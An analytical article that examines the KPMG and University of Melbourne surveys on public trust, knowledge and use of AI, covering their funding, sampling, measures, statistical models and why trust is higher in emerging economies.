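# The KPMG and University of Melbourne surveys on AI knowledge, use and trust

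## How the surveys were carried out and what they measured

The KPMG and University of Melbourne surveys are a series of four public-opinion studies of how much people trust artificial intelligence (AI), how much they use it and how well they feel they understand it. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management, and Steve Lockey, a research fellow, led the two largest, working with KPMG, an international accounting and consulting firm. People often cite those two as evidence that anyone who knows more about AI and uses it more will also trust it more, which suggests that teaching people about AI would make them less worried about it. How well the surveys support these conclusions depends partly on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

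### The research programme and its funding

The first study, in 2020, covered only Australia, and the second, in 2021, covered five countries. The third surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The University of Queensland and KPMG published it in 2023 as *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (the 2023 study). By the fourth study, Gillespie and Lockey were at the University of Melbourne. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (the 2025 study). As of June 2026, Gillespie and colleagues listed no later survey on the project's page. The universities and KPMG published the 2023 and 2025 studies as reports, not as journal articles.

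KPMG paid for a good part of this research. An Australian government grant and a grant for a KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust funded the 2023 study. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 study, with support from the KPMG partnership behind the Chair in Trust, which Gillespie holds. The 2025 study states that "the research was conducted independently by the university research team." KPMG staff, including the firm's global head of AI, sat on its advisory group, but all five authors belong to the university. The separation was less clear in 2023, when one of the five authors, Ali Akbari, was also one of the study's KPMG advisers. The two partners also describe the project's leadership differently. University of Queensland and KPMG credit the Queensland team with leading the design, analysis and reporting, while KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence*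 (2023) says KPMG Australia led the project.

KPMG also advises companies on AI, and its 2023 page links public trust to getting a return on AI investment. Its companion advice to business leaders, reproduced in Mondaq's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), recommends enhancing trust, improving AI literacy and strengthening governance. This commercial interest is a reason to read the recommendations more warily than the data, but not a reason to doubt the percentages. Even the unflattering findings could benefit KPMG, because evidence that companies govern AI badly also creates demand for advice on governing it.

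### Design

Gillespie and colleagues ran the 2025 study online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They chose countries to cover different regions, include leaders in AI activity and readiness, and span a range of scores on an index of responsible AI governance. They recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country through Dynata, a commercial firm that keeps pools of people willing to take surveys. Each national sample had to match official statistics on age, gender and region to within five percentage points, and most did. The main problem was finding enough respondents over 65, which the team could not do in eight countries. In Slovenia, this group made up 11% of the sample instead of the 27% needed to match the population.

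Because the national samples are equal in size, a "global" figure from the study is in effect an average across 47 countries, in which Estonia counts as much as India.

Respondents answered in a national language or, if they preferred, in English. Professional translators produced each translation, and a second group translated it back to check that the questions still meant the same thing. The team had already piloted the questionnaire on two samples of 751 and 793 people. It placed attention checks at two points in the survey and removed respondents who failed both or finished implausibly fast, as well as those who failed one check and also gave nonsensical or contradictory answers or repeatedly chose the same option.

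The questions on understanding AI came early, before respondents had read any definition of it, so people rated their knowledge of AI under whatever idea of AI they had brought with them. Then they read a definition adapted from that of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. After that the team assigned each person at random to one of four subjects:

- generative AI, which produces text, images and other content from a user's prompt
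- healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment
- human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion
- AI systems in general

Each person read a short description of their subject and answered the questions on trust, acceptance and emotions about that subject only. Subjects were allocated at random, so the four can be compared fairly. The headline trust figure of 46% combines all four. Of those asked about healthcare AI, 52% were willing to trust it, against 42% to 45% for the other three subjects, and leaving healthcare out would lower the overall figure to about 44%. Within a single country, only about 250 people answered about each subject. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of around six points either way, so small differences between countries on a subject such as generative AI could easily be due to chance.

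With nearly 50,000 respondents, almost any difference between groups will pass a test of statistical significance. Gillespie and colleagues therefore set a strict threshold (p < .001) and required a minimum effect size, a partial eta-squared of .03. This means, roughly, that they reported a difference only if group membership accounted for at least 3% of the variation in answers.

The 2023 study also used nationally representative samples of about a thousand people per country. Its questions were about AI in general and four applications: healthcare, human resources, public safety and security, and the recommender systems that suggest products to consumers. Generative AI was not among them. Only four of its 17 countries were emerging economies, compared with 17 of the 47 in 2025. The overall results of the two studies are therefore not directly comparable. Trust fell on matching questions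 in the 17 countries that both studies covered, although the overall share of people ambivalent about or unwilling to trust AI was 61% in the first study and 54% in the second.

### What the questions measured

Most of the measures combine several questions into one score. For each measure, the table gives an example question, the answers that Gillespie and colleagues count towards the headline figure, and the resulting share across all 47 countries.

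| Measure | Example of the wording | Answers that count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Willing to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system" | "Somewhat willing" or higher, seven-point scale | 46% |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Most AI applications "are safe and secure to use" | "Somewhat agree" or higher, seven-point scale | 58% |
| Acceptance | "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI" | "Moderately" or higher, five-point scale | 72% |
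| Worry | "To what extent do you feel" worried | "Moderately" or higher, five-point scale | 61% |
| AI knowledge | "Think you understand when AI is being used?" | "To a moderate extent" or higher, five-point scale | 52% |
| AI efficacy | "I can" evaluate the accuracy of AI responses | "Somewhat agree" or higher, seven-point scale | 60% |
| AI training | University course, work-based training, or formal or informal training outside work | Any one of these | 39% |
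| Regular use | "How often do you intentionally use AI tools" | Every few months or more often | 66% |
| Critical engagement | "Verify the accuracy of AI output before using it" | "Most of the time" or "always" | About half of employees |

The surveys measure trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system by acting on its output or giving it personal information. Perceived trustworthiness is only a belief about the system. More people call AI trustworthy than are willing to trust it, which Gillespie and colleagues explain by noting that holding the belief does not make a person vulnerable. More people also think AI systems are technically able (65%) than think they are safe and ethical (52%).

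The survey uses "AI literacy" as an umbrella term for knowledge, efficacy and training, which is generous because respondents only reported on themselves and never had to use an AI tool or spot an error in its output. The knowledge questions record how informed people feel. The efficacy questions record how capable they think they are, including at judging whether an AI answer is accurate, a skill that overconfident people would misjudge in themselves. Training is a factual matter, but the survey defines it loosely, so a computer science degree and an informal session outside work both count as a yes.

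The only test with right answers had three questions, which asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. All three do, so a person who answered yes every time would have scored full marks without knowing anything. Even so, 47% of respondents did not know that social media platforms use AI, though 90% use them. In the self-ratings, 48% fell into the low-knowledge group, yet 60% said they could use AI effectively. This may be reasonable, since using a chatbot requires only ordinary language, but it is unclear how far "literacy" here means skill rather than confidence.

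The share of people who count as regular AI users depends on the cut-off, and several cut-offs are defensible. Two in three people use AI "on a regular basis", according to the 2025 study, but that group includes the 15% of all respondents who use it only once every few months. Counting only people who use AI at least monthly lowers the figure to 51%, and counting only weekly or daily users lowers it to 38%.

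The contrast between trust and acceptance depends even more on where the line between answers is drawn. The 2025 study reports that 54% of people are wary of AI but 72% accept it. The middle answer on the trust scale is "neither willing nor unwilling", and the study counts the 19% who chose it as wary, along with the 35% who are actively unwilling. The middle answer on the acceptance scale is "moderately", and the study counts the 39% who chose it as accepting. If only answers above the middle count on both scales, more people trust AI (46%) than accept it (33%). The study's choice has a rationale, because "moderately" expresses some approval and "neither" expresses none, but it explains much of the paradox that people accept what they do not trust. The 61% reported as worried likewise includes everyone who is moderately worried.

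### Who answered

About half of the respondents (51%) have a university education. The team matched its samples to the population only on age, gender and region, so education levels could differ from those of the population. Gillespie and colleagues judge that education levels roughly match the population in most advanced economies but are too high in emerging ones, where people who answer online surveys also tend to be younger, richer and more urban. In the Indian sample, 87% have a degree. The team re-ran its country comparisons with age and education held constant and found the same pattern. This reduces the concern about those two traits but cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

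Polling by Gallup provides an outside check on the figures for AI use at work in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues reported that 37% of US employees used AI at work, at any frequency, in 2022 and 66% in 2024, though the two waves worded the question slightly differently. Gallup measures nearly the same thing and gets much lower figures. Den Houter reported in *AI in the Workplace* that nearly seven in ten US employees never used AI in their role in 2024. The share using it at least a few times a year was 40% in 2025, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, and 53% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). After nearly two years of fast adoption, Gallup's figure was still 13 points below the 66% that Gillespie and colleagues reported for 2024.

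Differences in the questions probably explain some of this, but not much. Both surveys count people who use AI at least a few times a year, and the 2025 study specified intentional use, which ought to lower its figure. But its respondents had just read a list of things AI does and answered many questions about it, which may have reminded them of occasional use. Occasional use is a large part of the total. Across the advanced economies, 65% of working respondents use AI at work, but only 35% do so at least monthly. The 2025 study also counts the self-employed as employees and Gallup does not, but that looks like a minor factor. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) included self-employed and gig workers in a Northeastern University survey and found that 45% of US workers used AI for work at least monthly in the summer of 2026.

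The panels are the more likely explanation for the gap. Members of a commercial panel have signed up to take surveys online. Gallup also surveys people online, but it recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the results to match the country on education as well as age, gender, race and region, as Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. In the 2025 study's US sample, 56% have a degree. Yet education and type of job can't explain the whole gap, because even white-collar workers fall well short in Den Houter's figures, with 54% never using AI at work. People who answer surveys online may also be keener on technology than others of the same age and education, which is harder to adjust for.

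The 2025 study's figures for AI use are probably too high, and perhaps far too high for American workplaces. The effect on its other results is less certain. A sample with too many AI users can still give a fair picture of how light users differ from heavy ones, but it is a poor guide to people who avoid both AI and online surveys, who may well include some of the most worried.

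## Whether people with more AI training, knowledge and use trust AI more

In simple comparisons, people with more AI training, knowledge and use trust AI more. Gillespie and colleagues found that 60% of people with AI training are willing to trust AI, against 37% of people without it. The gap is wider for high acceptance, which covers only the top two answers on the five-point scale, at 50% against 23%. They describe trained people as "almost twice as likely to trust and accept" AI, which combines two rather different ratios, 1.6 for trust and 2.2 for high acceptance.

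### Differences between groups

| Group | Willing to trust AI | High acceptance of AI | Have AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | 60% | 50% | – |
| No AI training | 37% | 23% | – |
| High income | 69% | 61% | 70% |
| Middle income | 45% | 32% | 38% |
| Low income | 32% | 20% | 18% |
| University education | 52% | 40% | 50% |
| No university education | 39% | 26% | 27% |
| Aged 18–34 | 51% | 42% | 56% |
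| Aged 35–54 | 48% | 35% | 41% |
| Aged 55 and over | 38% | 24% | 20% |

People differ even more by income than by AI training, and the two are correlated. Men and women do not differ on any of the main measures.

People who trust AI also use it more, with a correlation of .48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, if two respondents are picked at random, the one who trusts AI more will also use it more often about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Trust and acceptance correlate at .70, so the more trusting of the two will also be the more accepting about three times in four. Among employees, trust in AI at work correlates with AI knowledge, efficacy and training at between .23 and .45. At the bottom of that range, the more trusting of two employees will score higher on the other measure only slightly more than half the time.

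Self-rated knowledge and ability tend to show stronger links than training does. For example, employees' reports of benefits from AI at work correlate at .42 with how much they feel they know and .41 with how capable they feel, but at .24 with whether they have had training. Part of the difference arises because training is a yes-or-no answer, which carries less information than a scale. People who feel good about AI may also rate both its benefits and their own abilities generously, which would strengthen the correlations with self-ratings.

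### The model of trust and acceptance

Because all these factors overlap, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a structural equation model to the answers of 46,524 respondents. A model of this kind estimates several linked relationships at once, each with the others held constant. It works in three steps:

1. It combines related questions into underlying scores, allowing for the noise in each question. The literacy score draws on knowledge, efficacy, training and the short quiz on which technologies use AI. The trust score merges willingness to trust with perceived trustworthiness, which the survey elsewhere keeps apart.
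2. It predicts trust from literacy, expected benefits, perceived risks, and an "institutional" score for faith in current safeguards and in the organisations that develop and use AI.
3. It predicts acceptance from trust, and also directly from the other scores.

The coefficients are standardised, so they are all in the same units. The path from trust to acceptance is .43. If two people differ by one standard deviation in trust (a typical amount of spread) but match on everything else in the model, their expected acceptance differs by .43 of a standard deviation. Each factor's total link with acceptance is its direct path plus its path to trust multiplied by .43. For literacy, that is .12 + (.11 × .43), or about .17.

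| Factor | Path to trust | Direct path to acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Perceived risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

AI literacy matters much less to trust than what people expect to gain from AI and whether they think responsible people are in charge of it. Most of literacy's link with acceptance does not pass through trust. Gillespie and colleagues report that the results resemble those of the 2023 model. However, they have since added measures of knowledge and efficacy, so the literacy path is not an exact repeat.

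The gap of 60% against 37% shrinks to a path coefficient of .11 partly because the units differ. Expressed as a correlation between two yes-or-no answers, the gap is only a little over .2. The larger reason is that the model holds other attitudes constant. Trained people are more likely to expect benefits from AI (89% against 79%) and to think current regulation is sufficient, and the model's benefits and institutional scores capture those differences.

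If training teaches people what AI can do for them, and they trust it more as a result, the benefits path includes part of the effect of training, and the .11 estimate for literacy understates that effect. If people who are already optimistic about AI sign up for training, .11 may be too high. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not include any effect of literacy on trust through the other attitudes.

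### Why the model cannot show what causes trust

Each respondent answered only once, so it is unclear whether trust came before or after training, knowledge and use. Trust may lead people to use AI and take courses in it. Interest in AI could also produce all three, and people who rate their AI knowledge and efficacy highly are keener to learn more (r = .48). The model's good fit to the data doesn't establish the direction of cause, since a model with some of the arrows reversed can fit equally well.

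Trained people are 23 points more trusting than untrained people, and differences in income, age and education could explain some of that gap. A rough calculation from the published percentages shows that if trust depended only on income band, the gap would be about six points, because more trained people are well off. The same calculation gives about three points each for age and education. Together these make up only about half of the gap, even though adding them counts their overlap more than once. So the gap probably isn't just due to trained people being younger, richer and more educated, although occupation and enthusiasm for technology could explain much of the rest. The published diagram of the model includes education, with a path to acceptance of .03 at most, but not income.

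The institutional path of .62 has a different problem, because it links two measures that are nearly the same. The institutional measure covers whether people think current laws make AI use safe and whether they think companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest. The trust measure includes whether they think AI applications "are safe and secure to use". A person who thinks AI is managed responsibly will say yes to both. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is remarkably high for a social attitude. One likely reason is that many of the questions measure a single general feeling for or against AI.

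The model is better read as showing associations than causes. Gillespie and colleagues warn in their notes on method that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred", although they call the model's factors "drivers" and head one passage "AI literacy influences trust and acceptance".

### Trust and checking at work

The workplace results give further reason to doubt that trust leads directly to use. Employees' trust in AI at work correlates at .46 with how often they use it. But in a separate model, limited to employees whose organisations use AI, the path from trust to frequency of use is only .05 once literacy (.46), organisational support (.23) and a few other factors are held constant. Among employees who never use AI at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work. Use seems to depend much more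 on the job and on whether employees feel able to do it with AI. Practice also makes people feel more able, so some of the .46 path from literacy to use probably reflects the effect of use on literacy.

Another model predicts critical engagement, meaning how often employees check AI output and consider a tool's limits. Literacy has a path coefficient of .41 and trust one of −.24, so among equally literate employees, those who trust AI more check it less. This complicates the case for teaching people about AI in order to raise trust. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that trust should match a tool's reliability and warning against blind trust. The .41 may be inflated, because employees who say they can evaluate AI's answers are likely to say they do so.

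The findings on training are less favorable when they concern how people use AI. Trained employees are more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but they are also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), such as relying on output without evaluating it or putting company information into a public tool. The two results are compatible because critical engagement counts only answers of "most of the time" or "always", while complacent use counts any answer above "never". A generally careful person with one lapse therefore falls into both groups.

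Trained employees also have more opportunities to use AI complacently, since 82% of them use it regularly at work, compared with 36% of untrained employees. Gillespie and colleagues still found a small difference after adjusting for frequency of use. They suggest that trained people may trust AI too much, or may have formed habits before their employers wrote any rules. Training may also help people recognise their own lapses, in which case some of the difference comes from better reporting.

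### What happens when researchers test knowledge

Apart from the short quiz that counts towards the literacy score, these findings rest on self-reports. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested knowledge directly and found that people who knew less were more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or have it used. In four small polls the team ran, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite.

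In six of the team's seven studies, individuals took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions on topics such as how AI works and where it is used. In one study, 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. Respondents who got ten more of the 25 questions right rated their preference for AI about one point lower on a seven-point scale. Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers were more willing to have AI help write their assignments, although higher scorers may just have objected more to cheating. Converted into correlations, the results of the first five of these studies range from −.07 to −.32.

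Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to how magical AI seems to people who do not know how it works. When AI writes a poem or judges whether a joke is funny, these people are more likely to feel awe, which makes them want to use it. People who know that the system is matching patterns are less impressed. Statistical analysis in two of the studies supported this explanation. The last study tested it by randomly assigning 1,006 people to consider different kinds of task. Lower scorers were again keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but higher scorers were keener on it for tasks such as checking facts and sources.

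The remaining study compared 27 countries and provides the weakest evidence on literacy. Countries with higher scores on an index of AI "talent" were less receptive to AI in an Ipsos survey. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for income, education and life expectancy, the link shrank by about 40% but remained. However, the index draws on measures such as the number of people with AI job titles and the amount of online programming activity, which describe a country's AI industry but give little information about what an ordinary resident knows.

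One of the individual results also looks narrower after reanalysis. In a study of 401 online workers, people with lower AI literacy scores reported using AI more over the previous six months, averaged over five types of tool. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reproduced that result from the same data, but found that it came almost entirely from tools other than text generators, such as image generators and health apps. Each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with about one-third lower odds of having used one of these tools (an odds ratio of .68). For text generators such as ChatGPT, the odds ratio was .94, which is close to no difference. Lower scorers had apparently tried more kinds of tool without being much more likely to use a chatbot.

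Careless answering could produce some of this pattern, because a person who clicks at random will fail a knowledge test and also report using tools that few people use. Tully and colleagues screened respondents with attention checks, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

### Whether self-rated and tested knowledge explain the clash

Self-ratings probably explain part of the difference in findings. The study of 401 workers also asked people to rate their readiness to adopt new technology. Those who rated themselves readier had used AI more (r = .17), while those who scored higher on the AI test had used it less, even though readier people tended to score higher on the test. Readiness is not the same as self-rated AI knowledge, but the result shows that a self-rating and a test score can relate to AI use in opposite directions within one group. Still, AI training is a more factual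 measure than a self-rating, and in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people with training also trusted AI more.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the teams asking about different things. Tully and colleagues asked, for example, whether people would want an AI rather than a human to plan a date, while Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people were willing to rely on AI output. When Tully and colleagues asked questions closer to trust, such as whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, the negative link with AI literacy was weakest (−.07). The two teams' findings on beliefs about AI agree only in part. People with higher test scores thought AI more capable, much as trained people in the 2025 study expected more benefits from it. Higher scorers also thought AI more ethical and were less afraid of its effects on humanity (the correlation between literacy and fear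 was about −.11), whereas Gillespie and colleagues found trained and untrained people about equally concerned about negative outcomes. Tully and colleagues stress that lower scorers were keener on AI despite their fears.

Neither team changed how much participants knew about AI. Tully and colleagues say that literacy is hard to shift in a short time and leave the effect of AI education to future research. A study could separate the effect of learning about AI from differences in who chooses to learn by randomly assigning people to a course and then measuring their trust, use and fear. If the associations that Tully and colleagues found are causal, the course would make people less afraid of AI but also less eager to use it for tasks such as writing poems.

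## Why trust is higher in emerging economies

People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced economies do, and they also use it more and report more training in it. This pattern looks like further evidence that knowledge and use lead to trust. Gillespie and colleagues grouped the countries by the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as emerging.

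| Measure | Emerging | Advanced | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Acceptance | 84% | 65% | 19 |
| Regular use | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI training | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI knowledge | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| AI efficacy | 74% | 51% | 23 |
| See current regulation as adequate | 55% | 37% | 18 |

The researchers chose this grouping after seeing the pattern in their data, but this is less of a concern because the 2023 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG had already found a similar pattern. People in its four emerging economies, Brazil, India, China and South Africa, were more willing to trust AI than people in the other countries. The share willing to trust it was 67% in China and 56% in Brazil, compared with 35% in Germany, 32% in Canada and 16% in Finland.

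### Where the gap comes from

Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia account for much of the 2025 gap in trust. Between 62% and 79% of people in these countries trust AI, and their rates of AI use and training are the highest in the survey. Trust averages 70% across the six. The other 11 emerging economies average about 50%, which is still 11 points above the advanced economies.

Hungary, Poland and Romania fit the pattern least well. Only 41% of people in Poland trust AI, the same as in the United States. Over half of people in Hungary trust AI, yet Hungary has the lowest rate of AI training of the 47 countries (19%), and only half of its respondents use AI regularly.

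Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia are exceptions among the advanced economies, with comparatively high use, trust and acceptance of AI, according to *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Trust is low in Japan (28%) and Finland (25%).

### Benefits, institutions and literacy

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is more useful where other services are scarce, such as where there are few doctors. Among people with experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, 82% in emerging economies had experienced or seen benefits from it, compared with 65% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also have more confidence in big technology companies (84% against 64%) and in businesses such as banks and retailers (75% against 60%). Higher AI literacy is another suggested reason. In the University of Melbourne's *Global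 study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie emphasised the benefits and the growing role of AI in economic development.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that AI fills gaps in services. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are rich, yet they are among the six leading countries. Poorer people should also have the most gaps to fill, but low-income respondents trust AI much less than high-income ones. Respondents placed their household on a scale from the lowest income group to the highest, so the comparison is mostly between people in the same country. Trust is therefore higher in poorer countries but also among richer people. Perhaps AI fills gaps mainly for those who can afford a good phone and connection.

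Latin America helps to separate the explanations. The table averages the national scores that Gillespie and colleagues published.

| Average score | Six leading emerging economies | Six Latin American countries | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| AI efficacy (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Adequacy of regulation (out of 7) | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
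| Trust in AI (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Latin Americans expect as much benefit from AI as people in the six leading countries and feel about as able to use it, but they trust it much less. Expected benefits and self-rated ability therefore can't explain why trust is so high in those six countries. Views of regulation are much more closely associated with trust, although the two measures overlap.

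At the time of the survey, India was still debating a law on AI, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE had guidelines but no comprehensive legislation. In India, 73% of people thought the safeguards around AI were adequate, though fewer than half knew of any law or policy that applied to it. Such answers probably express general confidence in institutions or in technology, and may not be judgments of actual regulation.

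### Why the gap nearly disappears in the model

The gap between emerging and advanced economies remains when Gillespie and colleagues hold age and education constant. But in their structural equation model, living in an emerging economy adds almost nothing to acceptance, with a path coefficient of at most .03.

Both results can be true because the two analyses hold different things constant. Adjusting for age and education means comparing, say, a 40-year-old graduate in Brazil with one in Belgium, and the Brazilian tends to be more accepting of AI. The model also matches people on their trust in AI, the benefits and risks they expect, their AI literacy and their confidence in institutions. People who match on all of that will probably accept AI to a similar degree wherever they live. The countries still differ, but in the attitudes that the model holds constant.

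Gillespie and colleagues conclude that these attitudes partly explain the gap. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if something else raised all the scores together, such as enthusiasm for technology or a habit of giving positive answers. The published diagram also links the type of economy only to acceptance, so it does not show how much of the gap in trust would remain after accounting for these attitudes.

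### Who the online panels miss

The six leading countries also had the highest shares of graduates in their samples, from 74% in Saudi Arabia to 87% in India. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than their national populations as well.

Across all countries, graduates are 13 points more likely than others to trust AI. If 80% of a country's sample had degrees but only 20% of its population did, the survey would overstate that country's trust by roughly eight points. Subtracting that from Nigeria's 79% would still leave it far above any advanced economy. People who are not online are a greater source of uncertainty, because an online survey misses them whatever their education.

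Coverage probably distorts the figures for use more than those for trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns that the Nigerian sample may overstate exposure to AI. It also contrasts the survey's results on workplace use with data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises with income per person. Both sets of results could be right if educated people who are online use AI more in Nigeria than in Belgium but make up a much smaller share of Nigeria's population. Gillespie and colleagues say in a note that identifying which countries lead in adoption would take a different method, though their main text describes emerging economies as "leading the way".

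### Answering style and candour

People in some cultures may be more inclined to agree with survey statements, which would inflate trust, efficacy and approval of regulation together. There are hints of this in the results. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, most people told Gillespie and colleagues that AI regulation is needed, and most also said there is too much of it. Someone who wants some rules, but fewer than there are now, could hold both views, though some respondents may just have been agreeing. People in emerging economies also scored higher on the short quiz (70% against 61%), where the correct answer was always "yes".

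A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the whole pattern. It should also make people more likely to say that regulation is needed, but agreement on this is lowest in India (48%) and highest in Finland (86%). A habit of choosing high answers would also raise reported worry, but fewer people say they are worried in emerging economies (56%) than in advanced ones (64%). The gaps in training and use are also as wide as the gap in trust, even though those questions are about what people have done rather than their opinions.

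Fear of criticising the government could inflate some answers. In the 2023 study, 99% of Chinese respondents expressed at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and govern AI, according to the University of Queensland and KPMG, and some of them were probably not being frank. But in 2025 approval of AI regulation was about as high in India (73%) and Nigeria (70%) as in China (69%), although people in India and Nigeria can criticise the government more freely. Confidence in government is also only seven points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, while confidence in big technology companies is 20 points higher. A lack of candour may therefore have a large effect in a few countries without explaining most of the overall gap.

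### Other international surveys

The polling company Ipsos finds a similar divide, but more by region than by wealth. Stanford HAI reports that in Ipsos' 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, people in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous about AI, while people in China and Indonesia were the most excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) again found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

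Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, but its answers resemble those of Indonesia and Thailand. In all three, over 80% of people expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more are excited than nervous. Confidence in government may be part of the reason. In Singapore, 81% of people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States.

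Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also gives some support to Gillespie's point about economic development. It reports that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies. However, optimism about AI could produce both answers. Ipsos also interviews mostly online, so its surveys may share some of the same errors.

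### Whether the pattern holds within countries

Countries where more people have AI training tend to have higher trust. Calculated from Gillespie and colleagues' figures, the correlation is about .7 among both advanced and emerging economies, but among the emerging economies it falls to about .2 without the six leading countries. Lithuania is a clear exception, since half of its respondents have AI training but only about a third trust AI. Finland is another. In the 2023 study, people there were more likely than those in other Western countries to say they understood AI, yet they trusted it least. Tully and colleagues' weaker evidence from 27 countries also suggested the opposite pattern.

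The correlation with training is .7 between countries but only a little over .2 between individuals, so the country figure overstates how much training matters to individuals. National averages smooth out most of the differences between people, and countries differ in many ways besides training.

In the combined sample, trained people are 23 points more trusting than untrained people. About six of those points can be explained by trained people being more likely to live in countries where trust is high, so most of the gap must come from differences between people in the same country.

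### Whether the trust is justified

Gillespie and colleagues argue that high trust in emerging economies is not "blind optimism". People there are about as concerned about the risks of AI as people in advanced economies, and slightly more of them have experienced or seen negative outcomes (46% against 40%), but they also see more benefits. The researchers say lower trust in advanced economies can be seen as "appropriate rational caution" rather than a deficit, given how AI is currently used and governed and how little people know about it.

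The figures suggest that people in emerging economies know about the risks, but someone can know about them and still trust AI too much, and the survey did not measure how reliable the AI systems were. In both emerging and advanced economies, about 70% of employees who use AI at work rely on free public tools, so many of the tools are probably the same. If caution about these tools is reasonable in Germany, larger benefits might be a good reason for people in Nigeria to use the tools more, but not to believe that the answers are more accurate.
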